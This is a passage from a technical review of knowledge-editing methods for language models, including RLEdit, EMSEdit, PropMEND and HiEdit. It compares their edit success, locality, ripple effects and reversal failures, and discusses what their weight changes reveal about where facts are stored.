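The first part, $L_{base} = L_e + \lambda L_{loc}$, contains MEND's two losses. $L_{loc}$ always compares the edited network with the original one, so it measures the total drift from all the edits so far. Its weight $\lambda$ is 0.6 or 0.8, while MEND uses 10.

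The second part trains the editor to preserve earlier edits by applying the same losses to the ten previous requests, with weights that fall from 0.95 for the most recent to 0.60 for the oldest. The third part penalizes large weight changes, with $\eta = 0.0001$.

In training, the editor makes a sequence of edits. The program then adds up the rewards, adjusts the editor's weights once and starts again from the original network. It can back-propagate the total reward through the target network, so it doesn't need the trial and error of most reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues also weight all rewards in the sequence equally. Without the second and third parts of the reward, the objective would therefore be very close to the 2021 objective, but with much longer sequences of edits.

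The losses for earlier requests and the size penalty seem to matter less than the sequence training. Li and colleagues removed one component at a time in tests with 2,000 edits, made in 20 batches of 100. Without the sequence training, edit success on Llama-3-8B with zsRE fell from 88.7% to 0.6%. Removing the losses for earlier requests changed no score by more than 4.3 points on any model or dataset. Removing the size penalty changed none by more than 2.6 points, and some scores improved. Li and colleagues say the losses make very long sequences of edits possible and the penalty protects general ability, but 20 weight changes are too few to test the first claim, and these scores don't measure general ability.

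The main experiment consisted of 8,000 zsRE edits in 400 batches of 20. AlphaEdit, like MEMIT, has no trained editor. It removes the part of each weight change that would interfere with existing knowledge. The table shows edit success in percent and the time per edit, including any training or other preparation.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
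| Fine-tuning | 17.1 | 12.9 | 32.8 | 0.34 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.07 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.8 | 81.2 | 0.0 | 6.18 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| MALMEN | 9.9 | 46.6 | 0.0 | 2.28 |
| MALMEN, regularly retrained | 12.2 | 57.0 | 0.0 | 9.43 |
| RLEdit | 89.4 | 84.4 | 71.1 | 0.22 |

At these rates, all 8,000 edits take about 30 minutes with RLEdit and almost 14 hours with AlphaEdit. RLEdit's locality on Llama-3-8B was 44.8%, higher than the 38.6% the unedited model scored in a similar test by Wang and colleagues. The edits may therefore have also trained the model on the task, hiding some of the damage, as in MEND's T5 tests.

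The retraining result is weaker evidence than it looks, because retraining for longer might have worked better. According to the appendix, Li and colleagues retrained the editor after every three batches, or about 133 times. The extra time in the table comes to roughly 7 minutes per retraining, while MALMEN's original training and edits together took about 5 hours.

The comparison with AlphaEdit depends on how many weight changes the edits require. The next table shows edit success on Llama-3-8B with zsRE. The third row is from Wang and colleagues, and the others are from Li and colleagues.

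| Edits | Weight changes | AlphaEdit | RLEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 89.6 | 86.5 |
| 8,000 | 400 | 86.8 | 89.4 |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 16.2 | 81.4 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 77.7 | 91.4 |

AlphaEdit can handle thousands of edits in large batches but not one by one. RLEdit is much better at handling single edits in sequence, although Li and colleagues warn that its training can become unstable when edits are very frequent. RLEdit still forgets some edits. In the test with 8,000 single edits, the network answered about 80% of all requests and rephrasings correctly, but only 71% of those from the first 500 edits. On Gemma-2-9B, the figures were about 67% and 58%.

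On CounterFact, RLEdit scores lower than AlphaEdit on the usual measure but higher on a stricter one. The usual measure counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, so a network with random preferences would score about 50%. After 8,000 single edits to Llama-3-8B, RLEdit scored 66.4% and AlphaEdit 73.1%. When Wang and colleagues required the new answer to be the most probable one, RLEdit scored 27.9% and AlphaEdit 11.6%.

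Locality on CounterFact also fell, from 89.8% before the edits to 44.8% with RLEdit. The unrelated prompts in this dataset are questions of the same kind as the edited one, about similar subjects. After the edits, the network gave the edit's new answer a higher probability than the right one for more than half of these prompts.

Li and colleagues found that after 3,000 edits, Llama-3-8B did about as well on six general tests as it had before. But they made the edits in large batches, so they changed the weights only 30 times. They tested only edits to facts, and didn't check whether the model could use a new fact in multi-step reasoning.

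### Several gradient steps per edit

*EMSEdit* also trains on sequences of edits. In this setting, each of its two gradient steps has its own editor, so each editor can specialize in the gradients it receives. The editor for the second step is smaller.

As in batch editing, a size penalty replaces the loss on unrelated inputs:

$$L = L_e + \eta\sum_s\|\Delta_s\|^2, \qquad \eta = 0.5.$$

The penalty replaces a loss that took up 43% of RLEdit's training time. The formula penalizes each weight change separately, but the pseudocode penalizes the distance from the original weights. These differ over a long sequence of edits, because only the distance shows when many small changes have added up to a large one.

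The main test has 18,000 zsRE edits in 600 batches of 30. The methods tested include UltraEdit, another method that needs no editor training. The table shows edit success in percent and the time for training and editing on Llama-3-8B.

| Method | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 50.8 | 69.7 | 7.1 | 0.16 |
| MEND | 0.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 0.21 |
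| UltraEdit | 65.5 | 87.4 | 83.3 | 0.06 |
| RLEdit | 83.8 | 90.2 | 84.6 | 0.76 |
| EMSEdit | 93.6 | 95.4 | 89.6 | 0.30 |

EMSEdit had the highest edit success rate on every model. UltraEdit was faster and did less damage to unrelated outputs, with a locality of 49.9% on Llama-3-8B compared with EMSEdit's 42.2%. MALMEN was included only in the single-batch tests, so it can't be compared directly with EMSEdit on repeated edits.

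Baseline results vary a lot between papers. Fine-tuning succeeded on 69.7% of edits to Llama-3-8B here, but on only 17.1% in Li and colleagues' experiments and 9.2% in Wang and colleagues', even though both made fewer edits. The batch sizes differed, but the fine-tuning settings probably account for much of the gap, so a large lead over fine-tuning may mean little. RLEdit also took more than three times as long per edit here as Li and colleagues reported.

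More steps don't always help. In a separate test on Llama-3-8B, edit success in sequential editing was 89.3% with one step, 95.6% with two, 88.1% with three and 55.2% with four. With a single large batch, success kept rising up to four steps. One explanation is that in a sequence, every extra step leaves behind a change that makes all later edits harder.

With one step, EMSEdit did about as well as RLEdit had in the main test, although it had no loss term for unrelated inputs or earlier requests. This suggests that those parts of RLEdit's reward add little on zsRE. On CounterFact, neither method protected other answers well. After 8,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, locality was 40.6% with EMSEdit and 41.7% with RLEdit, although far more of EMSEdit's edits succeeded (94.2% compared with 64.0%).

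An editor can be trained on a much shorter sequence of edits than it will later make. In a test with 600 batches of four edits, EMSEdit trained on 100 batches did better than RLEdit trained on any number up to 600. This is useful when example edits are scarce, but the training examples came from the same dataset as the test, and real corrections may be less uniform. The evidence for EMSEdit comes only from its own paper, whereas two other groups have tested RLEdit, both times as a baseline for a newer method.

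### One batch, a new editor or a sequence

If the corrections can wait, applying them in a single batch is usually safest. Gu and colleagues report that MALMEN succeeded on 93.0% of 8,000 zsRE edits to a Mistral model when it applied them in one batch, while Li and colleagues report that it succeeded on none when it applied them in 400 batches. The two tests differ in other ways, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap.

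The owner could also keep the original weights and a list of all the requests, and apply the whole list to those weights in one batch whenever a new correction arrives. The editor would then always work on the network it was trained to edit. In the *EMSEdit* experiments, a trained MALMEN editor needed about 0.04 seconds per edit on Llama-3-8B, so 8,000 edits would take around 5 minutes. This works only if all the edits fit into one batch, and the owner has to remove outdated requests from the list.

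Retraining the editor can take hours, so it makes more sense after a large update than after every few edits. Retraining corrects the mismatch between the editor and the changed model, but it doesn't stop new edits from overwriting old ones. To prevent that, the training data would also have to include the earlier edits as answers to preserve.

An editor trained for sequences is most useful when thousands of corrections must each take effect immediately. Even then, collecting a day's corrections into one batch reduces the number of weight changes. For fewer edits, a method without a trained editor may be simpler and work better. With 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B in 20 batches, AlphaEdit, which needs no example edits for training, had a success rate of 94.5%, compared with 88.7% for RLEdit.

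## Checking what an edit changed and what it failed to change

Most of the scores in the previous sections come from the edited question, rephrasings of it, and questions drawn at random. An edit can do well on all of these and still leave the model giving wrong answers to other questions. For example, after MEND edited the model's answer about the president of Mexico, the model also named Andrés Manuel López Obrador as vice president.

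The table lists six checks someone could run after this edit, from the weakest to the most demanding.

| Check | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Edited question | Who is the president of Mexico? | López Obrador |
| Rephrasing | Who is Mexico's president? | López Obrador |
| Closely related question | Who is the vice president of Mexico? | Same answer as before the edit |
| Reversed question | Of which country is López Obrador president? | Mexico |
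| Consequence of the new fact | Which party does the president of Mexico belong to? | Morena, his party |
| Free text | Write a paragraph about Mexico's government | Fluent text that uses the new fact correctly |

The order is only approximate, since an edit can pass a later check and fail an earlier one. The difficulty of even the first check can depend on the requested answer. Hase and colleagues found that their editor succeeded on 97.4% of zsRE requests when the new answer came from the model's own list of candidates, but on 94.5% when it was the correct answer to a question the model had got wrong.

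### Why the usual measures miss the vice president

Before the edit, the model gave the vice president's name as "Yadier Benjamin Ramos". Any name would have been wrong, because Mexico has had no vice president since 1917. MEND's drawdown measures the fall in accuracy, so it doesn't detect a change from one wrong answer to another. MALMEN's locality measure would miss the change for the same reason.

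Comparing a model's answers before and after an edit, as De Cao and colleagues do, would reveal a changed answer to a closely related question only if the test includes that question. A random sample of questions would almost certainly miss it, so the check needs both the related question and a record of the model's original answer.

Mitchell and colleagues give other examples from T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters. They edited the model to name Michael Jackson as the artist who recorded *Thriller*. After the edit, it still named Pink Floyd for *Dark Side of the Moon*, but it now named Michael Jackson instead of AC/DC for *Back in Black*. An accuracy measure would count this error only if the test asked who recorded *Back in Black*.

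An edit can also fail to change the model's answers to some rewordings of a question. After an edit about who designed the Burj Khalifa, the model named the right firm when asked "What firm was behind the design for the Burj Khalifa?" but not when asked "What firm did the Burj Khalifa?" The second wording is awkward, but people do write such questions.

Hase and colleagues used Wikidata5m to measure how well edits preserve a model's answers to related questions. Each edit changes one fact about a person, such as an award Mary Good received, and the related question is about another, such as where she was educated. After a single edit, their trained editor preserved 63.5% of the model's answers to random questions but only 47.9% of its answers to related ones. With gradient descent, the figures were 58.6% and 41.5%.

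Most of the answers that changed were probably wrong already, because this model answered only about 10% of the questions correctly. On zsRE, the model kept about 96% of its right answers after an edit and 75% of its wrong ones. Adding related questions to the editor's training raised the share of related answers it preserved by 9.7 points, but somewhat fewer edits succeeded.

### Do the model's answers fit together?

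A model's answers may be inconsistent even before an edit, and the checks should take this into account. Hase and colleagues call a model's answers its beliefs, in the thin sense in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett ascribes beliefs to raccoons and even thermostats. They test whether these beliefs have some expected properties, such as staying the same when the wording changes.

The small models were rather inconsistent across rephrasings. They gave the same answer to a question and its rephrasing 69.5% of the time on zsRE and 25.8% on Wikidata5m. On zsRE, the figure was 91.8% for questions the model answered correctly and 61.4% for the others. If an edit fails to carry over to a rephrasing, the model may therefore have treated the two questions differently before the edit.

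The test for logical consistency used LeapOfThought, a dataset that pairs a fact with a claim whose truth depends on it. For example, "A viper is a vertebrate" implies "A viper has a brain". When the model accepted the fact, it judged the claim correctly 85.6% of the time, compared with 83.7% across all the claims, so accepting the fact made hardly any difference.

The contrapositive is a harder test. A model that denies the claim that vipers have brains should also deny the fact that they are vertebrates. When the model got a claim wrong, it rejected the corresponding fact only 16.5% of the time. All the facts in the dataset are true, and the model rejected 6.3% of them overall, so the two answers are only weakly connected.

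When Hase and colleagues used their trained editor to correct wrong answers, agreement between an edited question and its rephrasings rose from 61.4% to 94.5% on zsRE and from 24.7% to 84.6% on Wikidata5m. On LeapOfThought, they made the model accept facts it had rejected, and the share of claims it judged correctly rose from 58.3% to 75.5%. This was still below the 85.6% for facts the model had accepted without an edit.

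It isn't clear that a trained editor is needed for this. Gradient descent reached 72.5% on the same claims, and the 3-point difference is well within the margin of error. Adding the claims to the editor's training loss didn't help.

### Belief graphs

Hase and colleagues also tested whether changing the model's verdict on one claim changes its verdicts on others. They edited the model to reverse one verdict, recorded every other verdict that changed, then restored the model and repeated this for the next claim. In the resulting belief graph, each claim is a point, and an arrow from one claim to another means that editing the first changed the verdict on the second.

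| | FEVER | LeapOfThought |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,444 | 8,642 |
| Arrows | 1.88 million | 9.71 million |
| Other verdicts changed by an average edit | 180 (1.7%) | 1,124 (13%) |
| Right verdicts made wrong by the most harmful 5% of edits | at least 211 each | at least 2,752 each |

Hase and colleagues examined parts of the graphs and found no reason why some claims were connected and others weren't. They also tested whether the connections form chains, so that if editing A changes B, and editing B changes C, editing A also changes C. This happened in 67% of cases on FEVER and 24% on LeapOfThought, whereas they would expect 100% from a logically consistent model.

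The graph shows much more damage from the average LeapOfThought edit than the main tests did, where gradient descent changed only 4.5% of the other answers. The main tests included only corrections of wrong answers, while the graph also includes edits that make right answers wrong, which may disturb the network more. Testing an editor only on corrections could therefore underestimate the harm from a mistaken edit request.

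The graphs come from edits made with ordinary gradient descent, because it had worked better than the trained editor for single edits on these datasets. A connection in the graph depends on the optimizer as well as the network, since a different editor could reverse the same verdict with a different weight change and affect different claims.

### Reversed questions

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that MALMEN fails to carry an edit over from "What is the capital of France?" to "Of what country is Paris the capital?" This should count against its generalization score, because they define equivalent questions by their meaning and give such a reversal, about Beijing and China, as their example. But the zsRE test data contain only rephrasings that keep the same answer, so MALMEN's high generalization scores don't cover reversed questions.

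An edit's failure on the reversed question is unsurprising given how these editors work. The edit takes its keys from a question about France and shifts the output towards "Paris". The reversed question mentions Paris instead, so it produces different keys, and its answer is "France", which the edit did nothing to make more likely. Training on rephrasings can teach an editor to make edits that also work on other questions about France, but it never rewards making "France" a more likely answer to questions about Paris.

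Ordinary training has a similar weakness, called the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" may not learn "B is A". An editor that starts from the ordinary training gradient has to overcome this weakness as well.

Some facts have no useful reversal because the reversed question has many right answers. The question "Which country has Paris as its capital?" has only one. But after an edit about who recorded *Thriller*, a model asked what Michael Jackson recorded may correctly name many other albums.

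### The ripple effects of one fact

Reversals are one of several kinds of consequence a new fact can have. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests for these consequences. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, a member of parliament. The edited model should name Prince as a sibling of Carminowe and list "member of parliament" among the professions of Prince's siblings. It should still name Tyka Nelson as Prince's sister and Mattie Shaw as his mother.

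Liu and colleagues tested several methods for editing Llama-3.2-1B on this benchmark, which they call RippleEdit. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six kinds of question. "Continued training" fine-tunes all of the model's weights on the new sentence. "Fact in prompt" leaves the weights unchanged and puts the sentence before each question.

| Question about the new fact | Unedited | Continued training | MEND | PropMEND | Fact in prompt |
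|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who are Carminowe's siblings? | 13.5 | 11.4 | 11.7 | 25.0 | 31.9 |
| What do Prince's siblings do? | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 27.7 | 24.9 |
| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince)? | 9.3 | 89.3 | 69.8 | 85.7 | 22.6 |
| Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson (his full name)? | 8.2 | 93.0 | 80.8 | 82.1 | 39.2 |
| Who is Prince's other sibling? | 10.4 | 3.3 | 8.4 | 27.3 | 13.6 |
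| Who is Prince's mother? | 29.0 | 17.8 | 25.8 | 35.6 | 30.0 |

Continued training and MEND do well only in the third and fourth rows, where the right answer always appears in the sentence about the edit. A model can answer these questions by repeating the new name whenever one resembles the edit. In the first two rows, where the model usually has to combine the new fact with something else, both methods do slightly worse than no edit.

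The average over all the questions therefore depends heavily on how many answers appear in the edit's text. In Liu and colleagues' test set, the edit's text contained the answer to 31.9% of the questions.

Gaps in the model's own knowledge also lower the scores. The original benchmark leaves out questions that depend on facts the model doesn't know, but this can mean that each method is tested on different questions. Liu and colleagues instead tested every method on the same questions.

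### Training an editor for the consequences

PropMEND replaces the rephrasings in MEND's training with questions about a fact's consequences. Its gradient comes from the text of the new fact $f$, with the loss

$$L^I = -\log p_W(f).$$

For $P$ consequence questions $q_i$ with answers $a_i$, the training loss on the edited model is

$$L_e = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p_{\tilde W}(a_i \mid q_i).$$

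MEND's penalty for changing answers to unrelated questions remains.

In Liu and colleagues' dataset of invented people, each new fact is written as a short story. Adam Jacobson, for example, was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The questions are about these countries but don't name them.

The dataset covers 189 real people, countries, companies and other subjects, and 38 relations that a small model answered most questions about correctly. The editor was trained on 4,000 stories. Separate test sets contained subjects absent from training (such as Portugal), new relations (such as a country's largest religion), or both. The table shows the percentage of right answers for Qwen-2.5-1.5B.

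| Method | Familiar subjects and relations | New subjects | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| MEMIT | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| MEND | 12.3 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| PropMEND, larger editor and more data | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |
| Fact in prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

PropMEND scores 56 points higher than the unedited model when the subject and relation are both familiar, but less than 9 points higher when both are new. Putting the story in the prompt works almost as well for new subjects as for familiar ones, so the model has most of the knowledge it needs. PropMEND's edits often fail to connect that knowledge with new subjects.

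As on RippleEdit, the training questions account for most of the gain. In a version of PropMEND that edited only five layers, replacing the training questions about consequences with rephrasings lowered the score on familiar material from 56.7% to 10.6%. The score fell less, to 42.5%, when the gradient came from only the answer tokens instead of the whole text, and to 41.2% when PropMEND edited the top five layers instead of the five below them.

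Liu and colleagues enlarged the training set to 30,000 stories and the editor from 163 million to 3.4 billion parameters, more than twice the size of the model it edits. The score on familiar material became nearly perfect, but the score on new subjects with new relations didn't improve. On Llama-3.2-1B, a similar expansion raised that second score only from 18.3% to 20.9%.

A possible explanation is that the editor learns some of the answers itself. Its training repeatedly pairs stories about Kenya with questions about the country's capital. It could learn to write "Nairobi" into the weights whenever a story mentions Kenya, without linking the person to the model's existing knowledge. The larger editor's results support this to some extent. The edited model answered 98.5% of the multi-step questions correctly, although the unedited model answered only 91.2% of the corresponding simple questions,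 such as "What is the capital of Kenya?", correctly. At least some answers must therefore have come from the editor's training.

This can't explain everything, because PropMEND also does much better than MEND on new subjects. But some of its correct answers on those subjects may be right by chance. For example, three of the seven new countries use the euro, and so do several countries in the training data. A stronger test would use subjects whose answers never occur in training.

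PropMEND's side effects also depend on how familiar the material is. After its edits, the model's score on simple questions rose from 91.2% to 93.6% for familiar subjects and relations, but fell from 89.9% to 83.0% for new subjects and from 91.1% to 85.8% when both were new. A test with only familiar material would therefore miss the harm to the model's other answers.

On 50 examples, editing with PropMEND added 102 seconds to the time needed to answer the questions, compared with 1,059 seconds for MEMIT. Liu and colleagues tested only one edit at a time, so it is unknown whether the gains would hold for large batches or long sequences of edits, which cause problems for other editors.

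### Letting the model write its own answer

A score can also depend on how much help the model gets while answering. In teacher forcing, the model receives the correct beginning of the answer at each step and predicts only the next token. Suppose the right answer is "New York City" and the model predicts "San" as the first word. It still receives "New" before predicting the second word, so it can then predict "York" and "City" and get two words out of three right. If it had written the whole answer itself, it might have continued from "San" to "Francisco".

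The answer "San York City" from the MALMEN experiments is what one would expect from teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier words when it predicts the next one, but it doesn't prove that teacher forcing was used. In actual use, nobody supplies the correct first word, so scores computed with teacher forcing can make an edit look better than it is.

Liu and colleagues let the model write up to 20 tokens without help. They scored the results by searching the text for a correct answer and, separately, by asking GPT-4o-mini to compare the model's answer with the correct one. On the questions about Prince's other sibling and similar cases, the unedited model scored 51.1% with the text search but 10.4% with GPT-4o-mini. The search also covered the question itself, which often contained one of the accepted answers, so a model could score without writing anything correct.

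Twenty tokens are enough for a name or a date, but not for a paragraph about Mexico's government. In a longer text, the model may mention the new president in one sentence and the old one in the next, or repeat the new name where it doesn't belong. Liu and colleagues report that PropMEND tended to make the model's writing worse on tasks that required long answers. They call this finding preliminary and give no figures, but it means an editor that does well on multi-step questions can still fail the last check.

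### What a high score supports

High scores for edit success and generalization on the standard tests support only the claim that the edited model usually produces the requested answer to questions worded like those in the test. If the scorer used teacher forcing, even that claim needs a further test in which the model writes the whole answer itself. A high locality score shows that the model stayed accurate on mostly random questions or, if the test compared its answers with the original model's, that the answers stayed the same.

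That may be enough for a system that only answers short, predictable questions. For a general chatbot, the owner should also test related questions, reversals and consequences, using subjects and relations absent from the editor's training data. If the model has to reason from the new fact, putting the fact in the prompt is the better choice on current evidence, at least when the system can find the relevant fact for each question.

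## Reading an editor's weight changes as an explanation of the model

In training, an editor learns a rule for which weights to change to get a different answer. This rule may also reveal something about the target network, which is why De Cao and colleagues call their editor a "probe". If an editor can change one answer by altering mostly a few weight matrices, and other answers stay the same, those matrices may be the ones that produce that answer.

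The argument for reading an editor's weight changes as an explanation has two steps. The first is that training rewards the editor for changing one answer a lot and all others little, so it should learn to concentrate on weights that matter for that answer in particular. The second is that if changing these weights changes the answer, they produced it. This step is more doubtful, since an edit can also change the answer through parts of the network that didn't produce it.

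### How to take the reading

MEND's weight changes are poorly suited to explaining the model because the user picks which layers to edit in advance. KnowledgeEditor can change every weight matrix except the embeddings, so we can learn about the model from which ones it changes most.

To take the reading, one makes many edits, each to a fresh copy of the original network, and measures how much of the change falls on each matrix. Let $r(\Delta W)$ be the root mean square of a weight change's entries, which is the typical change per weight. One way to compute the share of matrix $\ell$ over $N$ edits is

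$$s_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{r(\Delta W_\ell^{(i)})}{\sum_k r(\Delta W_k^{(i)})}.$$

Dividing by the sum over all matrices $k$ keeps a few very large edits from dominating the average. Using the typical change per weight avoids a bias toward large matrices. If every weight in a network changed by the same amount, a matrix with four times as many weights as another would have a change with twice the norm, even though its individual weights changed no more.

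The resulting map of weight changes means little unless it is compared with the plain gradient and with fine-tuning. An editor that returned the gradient unchanged would also produce a map, but that map would show only where the loss is most sensitive to small changes. Separate maps for different kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and capitals, also help. If these maps are all the same, the editor may only have found a few matrices that are convenient for any edit.

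### What KnowledgeEditor changes in BART

De Cao and colleagues took this reading for the BART model that answers zsRE questions. The model has six encoder layers, which process the question, and six decoder layers, which generate the answer. The map covers the 96 weight matrices in these layers' MLPs and attention.

| Method | Where the average change falls |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Mostly the first encoder layer and the last decoder layer |
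| Fine-tuning of all layers | Almost evenly across the network |
| KnowledgeEditor | A few matrices, mainly the query and key matrices of self-attention |

Fine-tuning spreads its changes evenly across the weights because of the optimizer. De Cao and colleagues used RMSProp, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. On the first step, that average reflects only the current gradient, so a weight with a gradient of 0.001 changes about as much as one with a gradient of 10. Most edits needed only one step, so the map for fine-tuning is not evidence that facts are spread evenly through the network.

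KnowledgeEditor's changes are more concentrated, although nothing in its training loss rewards changing fewer matrices. The editor worked mainly by changing the query and key matrices in attention, which determine which other tokens a token takes information from. (These keys are different from the layer inputs that editing researchers call keys.) This surprised De Cao and colleagues. A new fact might seem to require new information, and so a change to the value matrices, which determine what information a token takes.

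They also point out that the changes are concentrated in the bottom layer, whereas earlier research on image classifiers had placed memorization in the top layers. This concentration may come partly from the gradient that the editor rescales, which is also large in the first encoder layer.

A second comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The gradient had a similarity of 0.45 with the change from fine-tuning and about −0.02 with the change from KnowledgeEditor, so the editor does much more than rescale a gradient step. De Cao and colleagues caution that similarities shrink quickly in a space with so many dimensions, so a low value may hide a real relationship.

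The same table gives a similarity of only 0.18 between two versions of KnowledgeEditor, one trained with rephrasings and one without, but their maps looked alike. The choice of matrices therefore seems more stable than the changes within them. This mildly supports the idea that the map reflects something about BART, though both versions share a design and most of their training data.

De Cao and colleagues call their analysis "very limited" and leave a proper investigation to others. They averaged over all their edits, so their map can't show whether different kinds of fact involve different matrices. Mitchell and colleagues' results point to other components, since editing MLPs worked better than editing attention on all four of their large models.

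### Which inputs an edit disturbs

Another way to learn from an edit is to look at the other answers it changes. If correcting the network's label for one image makes it misclassify certain others, the network probably uses some of the same weights for all of them.

Sinitsin and colleagues did this with their CIFAR-10 image classifiers, using gradient descent as the editor. In a normally trained network, most of the new mistakes after an edit were on images from the edited image's original class. For example, if someone edits the network to label a picture of a ship "truck", the network is most likely to make new mistakes on other ships.

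Sinitsin and colleagues also measured how much each edit changed the network's predictions on each of the 10,000 test images, using the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the edit. They then plotted 4,500 edits in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places edits close together if they changed the predictions on the same images. For the normally trained network, edits made for images of the same class ended up near each other.

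The pattern was less clear for the network that Sinitsin and colleagues had trained to be easy to edit. Its edits formed groups according to both the old and the new label, with a large mixed region in the middle. The fingerprints also varied in more independent ways. Since these edits did less damage overall, they suggest that the training had given the network representations in which an edit affects other images of the same class less. How a network responds to edits therefore depends on its training, even if its accuracy stays almost the same.

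These results are easier to interpret than Hase and colleagues' belief graphs, perhaps because a network with ten classes has an obvious way to group its inputs.

Sinitsin and colleagues also measured the damage when they edited only one part of the normally trained network. Its main body has four groups of layers, numbered from the input. The table shows the average change in test error, in percentage points.

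| Optimizer | Whole network | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 3.8 | 18.3 | 7.7 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| RMSProp | 2.3 | 22.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

With both optimizers, edits to the first group did by far the most damage, since every later layer depends on that group's output. The best place to edit was the whole network for gradient descent but the third group for RMSProp, so findings about where edits work best partly reflect the choice of optimizer.

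### An editor that chooses layers for each edit

HiEdit, the editor by Wang and colleagues, uses one hypernetwork to explicitly choose which layers to change for each edit and a second, built like MEND's or MALMEN's, to compute the changes. This design is based on the hypothesis that a network stores different pieces of knowledge in different layers, so changing the same layers for every edit does unnecessary damage.

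The first hypernetwork gives each candidate layer a score $z_\ell$. The $K$ layers with the highest scores get a mask value $m_\ell$ of 1, and the others get 0. This choice is a problem for training, because a small change in a score usually leaves the mask as it was, so the gradient is zero. Wang and colleagues therefore write the mask as

$$m = \mathrm{sg}(m - z) + z,$$

where sg means that back-propagation treats the expression in brackets as a constant. The value is still $m$, but the gradient is that of $z$, so training can raise the score of a layer whose edits help.

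The second hypernetwork gets RLEdit's reward, the negative loss. The reward for the first one is a difference:

$$r_{choice} = r(\text{chosen layers}) - r(\text{all candidate layers}).$$

If the loss after an edit is 0.40 with the chosen layers and would have been 0.45 with all of them, the reward is 0.05, so a choice earns a positive reward only if it works better than editing every layer. When Wang and colleagues gave both hypernetworks the same reward instead, scores fell by an average of 4%, although one of the versions they tested on Llama-3-8B did about as well with the shared reward.

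As in RLEdit, training has to cover a whole sequence of edits at a time. When Wang and colleagues adjusted the first hypernetwork after every edit, Llama-3-8B's edit success on zsRE was 36.8%, compared with 36.6% for the unedited model. Locality also stayed at its original level, so the editor had apparently learned to change almost nothing.

The extra hypernetwork has only 4.8 million parameters, compared with 153 million for the MEND-style editor it directs. Editing is also faster because the second hypernetwork has fewer changes to compute.

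### Which layers HiEdit chooses

For each edit, HiEdit picks from the matrices that had worked well for RLEdit. For zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, it picks six of 12 MLP matrices. The 12 are the gate matrices of layers 11 to 15, which control how much of the signal gets through, and the up matrices of layers 18 to 24, which expand the vector.

Wang and colleagues recorded which layers HiEdit chose in 2,000 edits. It chose layer 13 in more than 88% of them, while an even distribution would give each layer 50%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that layer 13 has a central role in representing knowledge.

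The HiEdit paper also compares two kinds of fact. HiEdit tended to select layers 20 and 24 for questions about music, such as "What type of voice does Ernst Kraus have?", and layers 14 and 15 for questions about disease, such as what caused Donna Reed's death. This suggests that the best place for an edit depends on the fact. The KnowledgeEditor map did not include this comparison.

The evidence is thin, because the two groups together have only 32 questions, and the published examples all ask for either a singer's voice type or a cause of death. HiEdit may respond to the wording of the question or the type of answer rather than the subject. Layers 14 and 15 each have only a gate matrix among the candidates, and layers 20 and 24 only an up matrix, so the difference could concern the type of matrix as much as the depth. The candidates also exclude the attention matrices, which KnowledgeEditor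 changed most in BART.

### What the choice of layers gains

In the main test of 8,000 consecutive single edits, HiEdit improved on RLEdit's scores by a relative average of 8.5%. Almost all of the gain in edit success came from Gemma-2-9B, where the success rate rose from 69.1% to 82.1% on zsRE and from 55.5% to 64.1% on CounterFact. On Llama-3-8B, edit success rose by less than one percentage point on both datasets, but the model kept more of its other answers and earlier edits.

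For example, an early edit taught Llama-3-8B that Bethlehem Steel built the ship USS Leedstown. After 2,000 edits with RLEdit, the model named General Motors, and after 10,000 it named Swan Hunter, a British shipyard. With HiEdit, the model still named Bethlehem Steel after 20,000 edits, although after 2,000 it had repeated the name over and over.

Using HiEdit as evidence about where facts are requires separating the effect of choosing the right layers from the effect of changing fewer layers. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of choosing layers at random and one way of choosing them by gradient size. They say the random tests used MEND-style editors, but the HiEdit scores printed beside those tests match the MALMEN-style version, so the table uses HiEdit's MEND-style scores instead. All figures are percentages for Llama-3-8B on zsRE, and the last column averages edit success and generalization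 for the first 500 edits.

| Matrices edited | Edit success | Generalization | Locality | First 500 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 (RLEdit) | 80.1 | 78.7 | 27.0 | 63.4 |
| The 6 with the largest gradients | 74.6 | 72.8 | 23.3 | 58.9 |
| 6 at random, only when editing | 81.0 | 79.4 | 30.3 | 69.7 |
| 6 at random, in training too | 80.1 | 78.3 | 33.6 | 68.0 |
| 6 chosen by HiEdit | 83.6 | 81.9 | 41.8 | 73.7 |

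Editing six random matrices worked better than editing all 12. That improvement accounts for about half of HiEdit's gain on the first 500 edits and for between a fifth and nearly half of its gain in locality. The rest of the gain is evidence that the choice of matrices matters.

Choosing by largest gradient did worse than choosing at random. This agrees with De Cao and colleagues' finding that a trained editor doesn't simply put its changes where the gradient is large. The poor result may be because the largest gradients tend to fall on the same matrices, so most of the edits are made to those.

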